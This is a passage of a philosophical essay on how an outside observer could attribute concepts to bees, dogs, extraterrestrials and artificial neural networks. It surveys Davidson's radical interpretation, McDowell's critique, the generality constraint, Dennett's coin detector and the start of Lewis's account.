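# Attributing concepts to alien and artificial minds from the outside

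## What it means to attribute a concept, and why a builder may not know the answer

To attribute a concept to a thinker is to claim that it can have thoughts about a certain thing or kind of thing. For example, someone might claim that a dog has a concept of its owner, or that a chess program has a concept of check. People usually need no theory to make such claims about each other, because they share a language, a kind of body and much of their upbringing. With other minds, some or all of that is missing. A biologist may ask what a honeybee can think about, and an engineer may ask what the numbers inside an artificial neural network stand for. An extraterrestrial mind would share no ancestry with humans. Nobody designed the representations in any of these minds, so an observer can't look them up in a specification.

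The philosophers W.V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis took up a general form of the question in the 1960s and 1970s. They asked how one could work out what a stranger means and believes, starting from nothing. Davidson called this task radical interpretation, and the name is still used.

### Content, concepts and attitudes

Suppose Ana looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. The content of her belief is what she believes, namely that it is raining. Content that can be true or false is called a proposition. Ben, who sowed beans this morning and now sits in a room without windows, hopes that it is raining. His hope has the same content as Ana's belief, but hope and belief are different propositional attitudes, which are states, such as belief or desire, directed at a proposition. Their different attitudes lead them to act differently, so Ana takes an umbrella and Ben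 goes to find a window.

A concept is a component that can recur in many thoughts. Ana's concept of rain is part of her belief about the weather, her memory that it rained on her wedding day and her wish that the rain would stop. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one standard view on which propositions have concepts as their parts, and another on which a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

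Someone who knows which concepts a thinker is using may still not know what it thinks. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a machine, it could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even knowing the whole proposition would not settle whether the machine has it as a goal or believes it. Attributing concepts still matters, because nobody can correctly attribute the belief that it is raining to a creature that cannot think about rain.

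Some representations are nothing like sentences. A mouse may have something like a map of the places it visits, and the map can be accurate or inaccurate. Chalmers counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes. When he writes about machines, he often prefers "goal" and "model" to "desire" and "belief", since people can agree that a machine has a goal while disagreeing about whether it has a mind.

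### Why correct sorting is not enough

The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that sorting things correctly, the obvious test for having a concept, is not enough to show that a creature has one. Wanderer's *Parrots* quotes his standard question about how a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things differs from a human reporter who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Both have what Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* calls a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a dependable tendency to respond one way to some things and another way to the rest. Artefacts can have one too. Brandom thinks the parrot lacks the human's grasp of what follows from a thing being red, for example that it is coloured and not green.

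Gareth Evans set out a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and it has become the usual starting point. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G*. A person who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad has everything needed to think that John is sad, even if the thought never comes up. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show from Evans's text that he pictured each thought as lying where two series cross. One series keeps the property and varies the object (John is happy, Harry is happy), and the other keeps the object and varies the property (John is happy, John is sad). A concept therefore has to be a part that can be reused in other thoughts. If the parrot's squawk occurs only as an undivided response to red things, it contains no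 part that the parrot could use in another thought, however well the parrot sorts.

Philosophers disagree about how much recombination an observer should demand. Evans limited the constraint to predicates that suit their subjects, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Some philosophers reject this limit, arguing that people can draw inferences from "Caesar is prime" and so must understand it. Evans also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that actual thought only approximates. Clapp and Duhau argue that he left three things unspecified: what counts as an ability, what it takes to entertain a thought, and which recombinations the thinker must manage. Strict answers to all three make the constraint implausible, and perhaps incoherent, while lax answers to all three make it close to trivial. *The generality of particular thought*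 rejects two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker version.

The choice matters for animals. Experimenters have trained honeybees to respond to relations such as *same*, *different* and *above*, regardless of what the objects look like. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, examines two earlier works by Carruthers, from 2004 and 2006, and finds no convincing grounds in them for thinking that bees satisfy the constraint. Part of the disagreement is about what the constraint requires. Clapp and Duhau read Carruthers as requiring only some of the possible recombinations, and they read the philosopher Elisabeth Camp as requiring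 that a creature be able to think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. A bee that could recombine its representations only with a flower in front of it might meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

Tests that psychologists devised for infants and animals may give odd results on machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a machine that passes one test for a concept may lack the other abilities that go with that concept in people.

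### Designed states and learned ones

An observer who wants to know what a thermostat's state represents can ask the builder, who installed a part that changes with temperature and decided which of its positions would stand for 60 degrees. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, while allowing that it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The thermostat fails Evans's test completely, since it cannot represent that the room is damp or that the bath is at 60 degrees. A state can therefore have content even though the system has no concepts.

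A bee has no builder, and natural selection shaped its nervous system without any plan for what the parts would stand for. A nineteenth-century critic of Darwin complained that his theory allows a perfect machine to arise without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this description in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* and thinks Darwin was right. He compares it to Alan Turing's idea that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. An observer of the bee has its behaviour, neurons and evolutionary history as evidence.

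A trained neural network's representations are in much the same position as the bee's, even though the network has builders. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use an invented example to explain how this happens. Lucie's bank rejects her mortgage application because a program called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550 out of 1000. SmartCredit has 1,280 "neurons" in ten layers. Each neuron is a small mathematical function that takes numbers from the previous layer and passes new numbers to the next.

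Such a network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Each connection between neurons has a weight, which determines how much one neuron's output counts in the next neuron's input. SmartCredit has about 150,000 of these connections. Activations are the neurons' outputs while the network processes a particular case. After training, the weights stay fixed, but each new applicant produces new activations. Chalmers compares this to human belief. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would hold a standing belief of that kind in its weights. A judgment that someone is making right now corresponds to activations.

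SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor. They repeatedly fed in a case, measured how far the network's output was from the assessor's score, and let the program make small changes to its weights to reduce the error. So the programmers chose the architecture, the data and the objective, and training determined the weights. Cappelen and Dever note that the same program, with a different training set, could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or their favourite films.

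Lucie points at one neuron in the middle of the network, which has just output 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole represents anything about her. The bank may be right, but its staff have no special authority here, because no one at the bank decided what that neuron would respond to. They would have to investigate it, much as a biologist investigates a cell in a bee's brain.

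This weakens an older argument for dismissing the whole question. John Searle held that any meaning a computer's states have comes from the programmer, but a programmer can hardly supply a meaning he never had in mind. Nanay (2006) observes that the opposite view, that the computer's content is not derived at all, looks increasingly promising as successful systems acquire abilities without built-in routines.

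### Why a label does not settle the matter

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, deny that a network's output means a credit score just because the bank wanted a credit score, trained the network on credit scores, and prints "credit score" beside the number. Likewise, if an AI system outputs the words "Lucie is high risk", it does not follow that the output means that Lucie is high risk. The engineers set the system up to produce English words, but the output could have some other content, perhaps even alien content, which none of our present concepts expresses. Getting from the words to the meaning requires an argument about what gives a system's outputs their meaning, and every such argument is controversial.

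SmartCredit's training rewarded the network for matching the scores of human assessors. Lucie's score of 550 could therefore mean either how likely she is to repay or what an assessor of the old school would have written down. These readings differ if the assessors were prejudiced against her neighbourhood, and the label on the screen doesn't help us choose between them.

Daniel Dennett made a related point with a much simpler machine. A soft-drink machine built in the United States contains a device that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state that Dennett labels Q, and people readily say that Q means "a US quarter is here now". Sometimes a worthless slug of the right size and weight also puts the device into Q, and people say it has made a mistake. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from American mints, on the same metal stock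 as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two coins apart. If someone ships the device to Panama, a quarter-balboa will put it into the same physical state, but there the quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Nothing inside the device has changed, but its American maker's label is out of date. Dennett thinks that what it means for the device to accept a balboa depends on what the device is now for. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it could detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody puts the device to use.

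Philosophers such as Searle and Jerry Fodor can accept all this for vending machines, because they regard talk of meaning in such devices as only a manner of speaking. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same treatment to people. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where a different species looks just like horses. Searle and Fodor would say that when Jones sees one of these animals, there is a fact about whether he thinks *horse* or thinks of the other species, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett denies that any such deeper fact exists. Both sides can accept that a machine's physical state and its maker's original label do not together determine what the state means. The coin detector supports this smaller conclusion about artefacts, but it does not settle the dispute about people.

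The bank chose SmartCredit to rate borrowers, and a follower of Dennett could say that this choice makes the output 550 a credit rating, just as the franchise holder's choice makes the coin device a balboa detector. The same reasoning does not apply to the neuron that put out 13,483, because nobody chose that neuron for a purpose, and any function it may have came from training.

### Theories of what fixes content

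A metasemantic theory explains why a state or expression has the content it has. For example, it is a semantic claim that the sign "+" means addition, and a metasemantic theory might explain this by how people use the sign. Chalmers sorts the main theories by whether they focus on a state's causes or its effects.

Informational theorists explain what a state represents by its causes and correlations. On this view, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around, and a neuron in the visual system represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when such edges are present. Error is a long-standing problem for this approach. The coin detector's state Q correlates with quarters, balboas and good slugs alike, so on the crudest version of the theory, Q means "quarter or balboa or slug" and the device never makes a mistake.

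Teleological theorists try to solve this problem by appealing to history. They look at what a state correlated with while evolution or learning was shaping it, which lets them say that a frog snapping at a pellet has mistaken it for a fly. For a neural network, training plays the role of evolution. On this view, the neuron in the middle of SmartCredit could mean something that no programmer intended, but any ambiguity in the training, such as the one between creditworthiness and the opinions of past assessors, makes its meaning ambiguous too.

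Other philosophers start from how a state is used. A state represents cats, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. On a classic version of the idea, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. Brandom's demand that the parrot draw inferences belongs to this family, as does interpretivism, on which a thinker's contents are those that a good interpretation of its behaviour would attribute.

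According to Chalmers, philosophers widely believe that neither information nor use alone can fully explain which concepts a system has. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better, but it often can't decide between several incompatible answers. Many theorists now combine the two. Nobody has a complete theory, though Chalmers expects that partial theories are achievable for certain systems or certain attitudes.

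These theorists disagree about which facts count, but many of them assume that the relevant facts are available to any observer. Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the facts about that person as a physical system. Chalmers wants to do the same for AI systems from computational facts (the network's structure, weights, activations and history) and relevant facts about their surroundings. Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, also starts from facts that any observer could have. If they are right, a good enough record of an unfamiliar mind would settle what it thinks, as far as anything can, even for an observer who had never talked to it.

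Davidson and John McDowell hold that understanding a thinker means sharing a world with it and responding to the same things for reasons that both can recognise. McDowell calls the rival picture, in which the observer stands outside and compares the thinker's concepts with the world, the "sideways-on view". If he and Davidson are right, an observer without this common ground would not understand the thinker even if the record were complete.

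## Understanding from within a shared world: Davidson and McDowell

Davidson opens his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation" with a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". A German speaker knows that Kurt has said that it is raining. Davidson asks what an interpreter could know that would let her understand Kurt's words, and how she could come to know it if she started with no German. He thinks the same question arises between speakers of the same language. If Kurt had said "It is raining", an English speaker would assume that he meant by those words what she means by them, and that assumption needs support too.

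The interpreter has no dictionary or bilingual friend, and she can't assume she knows Kurt's beliefs or intentions. The philosopher Paul Grice had explained what a speaker means in terms of what he intends his hearers to think. But Davidson held that nobody can identify such intentions before interpreting the speaker's language, as *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* explains. The interpreter therefore has only the sentences Kurt utters and the circumstances in which he utters them.

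### From utterances to a theory of truth

The interpreter begins by noting which sentences Kurt holds true, or accepts, and when. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means, because he asserts it with apparent sincerity or nods when she repeats it. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson as looking for evidence far enough from the concept of meaning to help explain it. Holding a sentence true is still an attitude, so Davidson starts with slightly more information about the mind than Lewis, who starts from the physical facts.

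Next she matches the sentences to circumstances that she can see for herself. On Saturday at noon Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near him. On Sunday it is dry and he rejects the sentence. After many observations of Kurt and his neighbours, she has support for a generalisation:

*A speaker of Kurt's language holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.*

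Davidson did not expect this to hold without exception, because people misjudge the weather. She is looking for the best overall fit.

She can't yet infer the sentence's meaning from the correlation, because whether Kurt holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes, and she knows neither. Suppose "Es regnet" meant that the sun is shining, and Kurt believed on every wet day that the sun was shining and on every dry day that it wasn't. He would accept the sentence on the same occasions as before. She could therefore keep any meaning for the sentence, as long as she attributed strange enough beliefs to Kurt.

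Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity. The interpreter holds belief fixed, as far as she can, and solves for meaning. She assumes that most of Kurt's beliefs are true by her own standards. If he accepts "Es regnet" when it rains, then he probably believes that it is raining, and the sentence probably means that it is raining. Cook, in a thesis that defends Davidson, says that an interpreter has to count a speaker right in most matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into principles of coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter looks for an interpretation that makes Kurt's beliefs largely consistent. Under correspondence, she takes him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place.

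Charity allows an interpreter to attribute some mistakes. Say a neighbour's garden hose sprays Kurt's window one dry afternoon, and Kurt looks up and says "Es regnet". The interpreter could count him as right by taking the sentence to be about water on glass, but then she would misread him whenever he said it in an open field. It is better to conclude that he mistook the spray for rain, since she can see why someone would make that mistake. Davidson came to stress that an interpreter should avoid attributing errors she can't explain, which is a different aim from attributing as few errors as possible.

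Kurt can produce many more sentences than she will ever hear, so she can't simply list them with the conditions under which each is true. She needs a finite set of rules that covers them all. Davidson took the form of these rules from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. A tiny piece of such a theory for German might look like this:

- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "ist weiß" is true of a thing if and only if it is white.
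- "ist kalt" is true of a thing if and only if it is cold.
- A name followed by one of these predicates makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

From these rules she can work out that "Schnee ist weiß und Schnee ist kalt" is true if and only if snow is white and snow is cold, even if she has never heard the sentence before. Tarski had assumed that he knew what the sentences of a language meant and used that knowledge to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that the interpreter understands what truth is, and used the theory to find out what sentences mean.

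She tests the rules against her record of what Kurt holds true. Davidson suggested starting with logical words. If Kurt accepts a compound with "und" exactly when he accepts both of its parts, "und" probably means "and". Next she turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which he accepts or rejects as his surroundings change. She leaves for last the sentences he accepts whatever his surroundings, and those on which his neighbours disagree with him.

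This procedure faces a well-known technical problem. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. It is also true if and only if grass is green, because an "if and only if" statement is true whenever both sides are true. Nobody would accept the second version as telling them what the sentence means. Davidson replied that the interpretation of a word has to fit all the sentences it occurs in. "Schnee" also occurs in "Das ist Schnee", which Kurt accepts when he is pointing at snow and rejects when he is pointing at a lawn, so rules that connect "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong result for that sentence. Quine's question about translation was how many rival interpretations survive even this test.

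Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, argues with some admitted simplification that the procedure implies a creature has thoughts if all the evidence about its dispositions to speak and act would confirm some theory of interpretation for it, given a suitable charity constraint. No one has to actually interpret the creature, but an interpretation must be possible, and charity ties it to the interpreter's own view of the world.

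### Why Davidson thought it takes two

Whenever it rains near Kurt, light from the raindrops enters his eyes and sets off activity in his nerves. He accepts "Es regnet" both when the rain falls and when those nerves fire. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether his sentence is about the weather or his own nerve endings. In "Rational Animals" (1982) and a series of later papers, Davidson answered this worry with an idea he called triangulation.

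He compared it to judging distance. Someone fixed to one spot can tell an object's direction but may not be able to tell its distance. With a second point of observation, she can draw two lines and see where they cross. Kurt's reaction gives one line, running back from his words through his nerves and the light to the rain. The interpreter's reaction to the rain gives another. She finds rainy occasions similar to each other, and she finds Kurt's reactions on those occasions similar too. The two causal chains pass through different eyes and nerves and first meet at the rain, so the rain is what Kurt's sentence is about.

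Davidson also used triangulation to explain how a creature could have the idea of being wrong. He held that nobody can have beliefs without grasping that a belief may be false, and that a creature alone cannot get this idea. If two creatures usually react together and one day only one of them reacts, the difference makes it possible to think that one of them has made a mistake. Two animals can reach this point without words, but Davidson thought that only communication in language could give them the idea of a truth that both are trying to get right. He concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

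Midtgarden (2026) discusses the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg's reading of Davidson, on which people who triangulate create meaning together in particular circumstances. Ramberg compares this view to that of Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher who modelled interpretation on dialogue. If Ramberg is right, someone who watched Kurt through one-way glass would have no part in creating the meaning she was trying to understand, but she might still understand it. Kurt and his neighbour triangulate with each other, and a hidden observer who can see both of them and the rain can see all three corners of the triangle. Davidson's account requires two creatures who respond to each other, but he gives no obvious reason why the interpreter must be one of them.

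The crossing of two causal chains can show that Kurt is talking about something outside his body, but not whether he thinks of it as rain, as bad weather or as water for the beans, because all of these are in the same place at the same time. To settle that, Davidson has to go back to the rest of the theory and see how Kurt uses the words in other sentences.

Davidson and Gadamer disagreed about what two people must share before they can converse. Gadamer held that a conversation presupposes a common language, or at least that the speakers must work one out before they can agree about anything. Davidson replied that they need shared objects, and that any common language comes out of the conversation. According to *Gadamer and Davidson on Plato's Dialectical Ethics* (2014), McDowell and Richard Rorty both thought Gadamer offered a way past what they saw as the limits of Davidson's theory. McDowell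 thought Davidson's main failing concerned how the shared world gets into thought.

### McDowell on reasons and causes

*Mind and World*, which McDowell gave as lectures in 1991 and published in 1994, is about how concepts connect minds with the world. Pietroski explains its central problem with the example of Holmes and Watson looking at the same scene. At first only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. Differences in the two men's histories and physiology help cause their different judgments. But Holmes also has reasons. He has noticed marks on the skin and knows that snakes leave such marks, and when Watson sees those reasons he changes his mind. If we say only that the scene affected the two men differently, we leave out the reasons Holmes had and Watson at first missed.

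McDowell distinguishes having a reason from having an excuse. He imagines a person who turns up in a place from which the authorities have banished her. If a tornado dropped her there, nobody can blame her, but that doesn't show she was entitled to be there. Likewise, if rain simply triggers a belief in Kurt's head, as a blow on the knee triggers a kick, we can't blame Kurt for the belief, but we also can't say he has a good reason for it.

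Davidson argued that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. In his view, experience causes beliefs but doesn't justify them. McDowell agrees that a reason and the belief it supports must both have content, because a sensation without content can't support one conclusion over another. But he concludes that experience must already have conceptual content if it is to give people reasons. When Kurt looks out of the window and nothing is misleading him, he takes in *that it is raining*, which is the same thing he can go on to believe.

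A thinker doesn't choose the contents of her experience, but she decides whether to accept them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she rejects what her experience presents.

This account requires that the world be thinkable. McDowell says that when someone thinks truly, what she thinks is what is the case. For example, *that spring has begun* can be both a fact and something a person thinks. On his view, facts can be the contents of thoughts, so a fact can be a reason without any intermediary between it and the thinker. This does not mean that thinking something makes it true, since people often think things that are false.

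McDowell also thinks that Davidson's charity comes too late to help. Suppose someone worries that he is a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding signals to his nerves. On Davidson's approach, a correct interpretation would give the brain mostly true beliefs about its electronic surroundings. McDowell finds no comfort in this, because it keeps the beliefs true by making the brain's owner unsure what he believed. Pietroski answers that Davidson's worked-out theory of meaning implies that beliefs are mostly true, and that truth is already a relation between thoughts and the world. He concludes that anyone who accepts the theory has no reason to fear that thought is out of touch with the world.

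Pietroski's defence seems right about truth, but it doesn't answer McDowell's question about reasons. A theory could guarantee that most of the brain's beliefs are true and still leave it unclear whether the brain has any grounds for them.

### The view from sideways on

In the second lecture, "The Unboundedness of the Conceptual", McDowell uses these ideas against the sideways-on view, on which a boundary separates a system of concepts from the world. In *McDowell and Idealism*, Haddock distinguishes two versions of this view. In the more ordinary version, the everyday world lies outside the boundary. In the version McDowell finds in Kant, a further reality that nobody can experience lies outside it. McDowell rejects both because nothing beyond the boundary could be a reason for anything within it.

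He then considers people whose thinking we can't yet follow. He grants that it can take work to find out what such a person thinks, and that the world she deals with is already in our view. An interpreter with no German can see the rain as well as Kurt can.

McDowell describes the interpreter as coming to share a standpoint with the other thinker, from which the two can attend to the world together. Panda quotes the passage at length in *Gadamer, McDowell, and the Phenomenology of Understanding*. McDowell denies that the interpreter can already make out the shape of Kurt's system of concepts and its relations to the world, with only the details left to fill in.

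Suppose the interpreter draws the outline as a box in Kurt's head, labeled X, with an arrow to it from the rain. She has good evidence for the arrow, since X becomes active whenever it rains, but she can't say whether the rain gives Kurt a *reason* for X. If X is the thought that it is raining, seeing the rain is an excellent reason for it, but if X is the thought that today is Tuesday, the rain is at most a cause. So while the box is empty, the arrow can only stand for a cause. She can see Kurt's reasons only once she fills the box in, and then she is using the concept of rain herself. She sees, as Kurt does, that a falling drop supports the thought and that the thought supports taking an umbrella.

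Sharing a standpoint in this sense doesn't require agreement or special sympathy. Panda quotes Gadamer's remark that understanding what a person says means coming to an understanding about the subject matter, not getting inside the person and reliving his experiences. The interpreter may think Kurt is wrong about the garden hose, as long as she can consider, as he did, whether it was raining.

### Friedman's objection and the reply through Gadamer

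In a review of *Mind and World*, the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that McDowell's position leads to relativism. McDowell says that people learn what is a reason for what by growing up in a language, which stores the accumulated wisdom of a tradition. There are many languages and traditions, so there should be many systems of reasons. McDowell also says that the world is made up of the sort of thing one can think. Friedman concluded that each tradition would have its own "world". If the contents of an alien thinker's thoughts are not yet available to us, he asked, how can the world that corresponds to them be available?

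His question challenges what McDowell calls obvious, that the opaque thinker's world is already in view. Panda divides the objection into three charges: that McDowell's view would make understanding relative to a tradition, that it would turn the world into a construction out of concepts, and that it would leave people from different traditions with no common ground.

McDowell's reply draws on Gadamer, who used the word "horizon" for the range of what a person can see from a given place in history. Gadamer said that people's horizons fuse when they come to understand each other across traditions. McDowell says that a horizon is never closed. Part of having a view of the world is being ready for correction, including correction from people with other views. He takes talk of different "worlds" to be only imagery for different ways of seeing one world. Gadamer likewise held that every worldview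 is directed at the world itself and can extend to take in any other.

Suppose a reindeer herder has a concept for snow with a crust that will bear a reindeer but not a loaded sledge. A visitor who lacks the concept can already see the snow, which is all McDowell needs when he says that the herder's world is in view. Friedman could object that the visitor can't yet see *that this crust will bear a reindeer*, and that on McDowell's own account the world consists of facts like this one. McDowell can agree, because on his account the world contains whatever is thinkable, including what nobody has thought yet. The fact was there for anyone to think once they had the concept, and the visitor gets the concept by going out on the snow with the herder.

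This answers the charge that the two live in different worlds, as long as the visitor can learn what the herder knows. Panda believes that McDowell needs more help from Gadamer's account of conversation, in which understanding happens to the partners and neither controls it. This plausibly describes how people come to understand each other when they succeed, but it doesn't ensure that they always can. Gadamer argued that historical worlds are open to one another because each is a human world with a language, which is true of Kurt's world and the herder's but not of a bee's.

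### Dogs, and minds without a human upbringing

McDowell uses the word "concept" in a demanding sense, on which only thinkers who can examine their reasons for what they think have concepts. Someone with the concept of rain, for example, can ask whether a wet pavement is good enough evidence of rain. Children acquire this ability, which McDowell calls second nature, as they learn a language. By this standard bees and dogs have no concepts. This is compatible with Carruthers's claim that bees have concepts, because Carruthers requires only a certain amount of recombination. As Pietroski notes, McDowell still allows that a scientific psychology may attribute nonconceptual content to brain states.

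Rorty took a harsher view, writing that knowledge, concepts and inference "descend on the shoulders of the bright child" at about the age of four and do not exist in even a primitive form before then. He compared the awareness of other animals to the workings of computers and record changers. In *Dogs and Concepts*, Crary (2012) thinks McDowell's critics are wrong to attribute a similar view to him, since he rejects the idea that animals are automata. But she also thinks his technical use of "concept" makes it hard to see why they are wrong. She proposes a more flexible notion of a concept that could apply to some animals that can't step back and assess their reasons. In her view, a dog may be partway along a path of rational development.

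Davidson had a separate argument that dogs don't have beliefs. In "Rational Animals" he discussed an example borrowed from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat and ends up barking at an oak tree. People say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak, which is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and he couldn't see what would settle the question. With people, such differences in description matter. In Crary's example, her young daughter may believe that she has handed over a piece of mail without believing that she has handed over a tax letter, although the mail is a letter from the tax office. Philosophers call this feature semantic opacity, and Davidson thought descriptions of animals lacked it.

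Crary replies that descriptions of dogs' beliefs have this feature too. Her dog may believe that the two of them are walking on a street, but it does not believe that they are walking down a street named after a famous president, even if the sign has "JFK" on it. Her example shows that some descriptions of the dog's thought are wrong although they pick out the right object. But ruling out the president is easier than saying which description is right. The dog may be thinking of a street, a hard path between smells, or the way to the park. Davidson had this kind of doubt about the oak. To settle which description fits the dog's thought, an observer would need many more facts about what the dog does on other surfaces and routes.

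Crary draws evidence from people who lived with dogs and wrote about them. The philosopher George Pitcher had a housetrained dog, Remus, who objected to a strange dog staying in the house. Remus walked up to Pitcher's chair while he was sitting in it and urinated on the rug. Pitcher took this as a protest. But dogs also mark their territory when another dog arrives, which would explain the behavior without any protest. Pitcher knew Remus well and may have had good grounds for his reading, but we can't tell from a single story which explanation is right.

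These stories do count against the idea that people must share a language with a creature before they can share a world with it. Pitcher and Remus shared a house, a routine and a visitor, and each adjusted to what the other did. But dogs are an unusually favourable case. People bred them to live in human households, and someone who has lived with a dog for ten years has a kind of evidence about it that no one has about a bee.

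Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more) have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their training data contain much of what McDowell means by a tradition, but a model that handles only text has never experienced rain alongside anyone. In a 1990 paper on Alan Turing's test for machine thought, Davidson argued that an interpreter could not tell what a computer meant from its typed answers alone. She would also have to see how its words connected with objects and events. By that standard, fluent conversation about the weather is poor evidence that a machine has a concept of rain.

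Haddock raises a more general problem, which he calls, adapting a phrase of Jonathan Lear's, a case of the disappearing "our". McDowell treats what lies outside *our* concepts as lying outside concepts altogether, as if anything thinkable were thinkable by us. Yet McDowell also holds that thinkers are living, embodied beings, and that humans' innate endowment limits what they can become able to think. Haddock borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine. Such people could never grasp some facts that we can, and there could be higher beings to whom we stand in the same relation.

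If such beings exist, we may be unable to share their standpoint however long we talk to them. McDowell describes only one way to understand a thinker, and we could not use it to understand them. The embodiment requirement raises a different problem. Haddock reads McDowell as saying that only a living thing could exercise concepts. Taken literally, this would rule out every artificial neural network, regardless of what it does. The argument about reasons and causes doesn't depend on this requirement, and someone could accept McDowell's account of understanding without it.

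### Whether another starting point is possible

Davidson and McDowell make it very plausible that interpreters do start from a shared world. A linguist who arrives without a translator picks up a stick or points to the fire, and relies on her hosts to notice the same things. Parents teach first words in much the same way. The stronger claim that no one could start from anywhere else needs a separate argument, and neither philosopher's argument quite establishes it.

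The argument for charity does show that an interpreter must assume something about what Kurt believes, since otherwise any meaning will fit. But she could assume that he believes what is reasonable given what has happened to him, rather than that he agrees with her, and she could work out what is reasonable even for a creature with very different senses. Karl von Frisch did something close to this with honeybees in the 1940s. People can barely detect the polarisation of light from the sky, but von Frisch turned a polarising sheet above dancing bees and found that the direction of their dances changed. He identified what the bees were responding to, though it was not salient to him. He still had to find it in a world he shared with the bees, and he needed physics to do so.

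Triangulation is one way to pick out the rain from the other causes of Kurt's words. Teleological theories instead use the history of Kurt's mental state, and they need no second creature. Davidson could answer that such a history gives a creature reactions without giving it the idea that it might be wrong. That would be a good reason to deny that the creature has beliefs in his sense, but it would not stop an observer from finding out what its states represent.

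McDowell's argument is the hardest of these to answer, but it is also easy to overstate. He has shown that a purely causal description doesn't show one thing as a reason for another, but the causes may still determine what the reasons are. A list of which square each piece of wood stands on never mentions check, but together with the rules of chess it determines whether the king is in check. McDowell would object that someone outside a system of concepts doesn't have the rules of reasoning. He also argues, against functionalism, that no account of causal roles could supply them. An opponent can reply that the observer brings her own grasp of reasons, as Davidson's interpreter does, and applies it to a record she has collected entirely from outside.

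Even so, she can't say what Kurt believes without using a concept of rain. Haddock's distinction between referring to a fact and expressing it helps explain why. An observer with a complete record of Kurt's life but no concept of rain might predict every time he would say "Es regnet". She could refer to his belief as "the one he has when he says those words", but she could not tell anyone that he believes it is raining.

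## Content fixed by facts any observer could have: Lewis and Dennett

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but starts with no idea of what he believes, wants or means. She knows how his body moves, what light and sound reach it, what each of its particles is doing and has done, and what he would have done in other circumstances. Lewis calls these facts P, and the interpreter's problem is to work out from P what Karl believes, wants and means.

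The interpreter wants a list of Karl's beliefs and desires in her own language, a list of the same beliefs and desires in Karl's language, and a grammar that gives the truth conditions of each of his sentences. Lewis keeps the two lists separate because she might learn that Karl, who speaks Pig Latin, accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" before she learns that he believes snow is white. Both lists record degrees of belief and desire, so Karl may be 90 per cent confident that it will rain but want rain only mildly.

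Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes one thing and not another. Nobody could carry out the interpretation, and Lewis isn't proposing that anyone try. He assumes that two Karls with exactly the same physical facts, history included, couldn't differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. If Lewis is right, living alongside Karl may be the best way to find out what he thinks, but it isn't part of what makes it true that he thinks it. Lewis can therefore agree with Davidson and McDowell that people learn about each other by sharing a world, so pointing this out isn't enough to answer him.

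### What the interpreter brings with her

P describes Karl only in physical terms, so the interpreter needs a way to get from those facts to his thoughts. Lewis gives her a "general theory of persons", a collection of commonsense platitudes about how a person's beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to each other, to what he senses and to what he does. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the jug will usually reach for the jug. The interpreter assigns particular beliefs, desires and meanings to Karl, and she may keep them only if together they more or less fit the platitudes.

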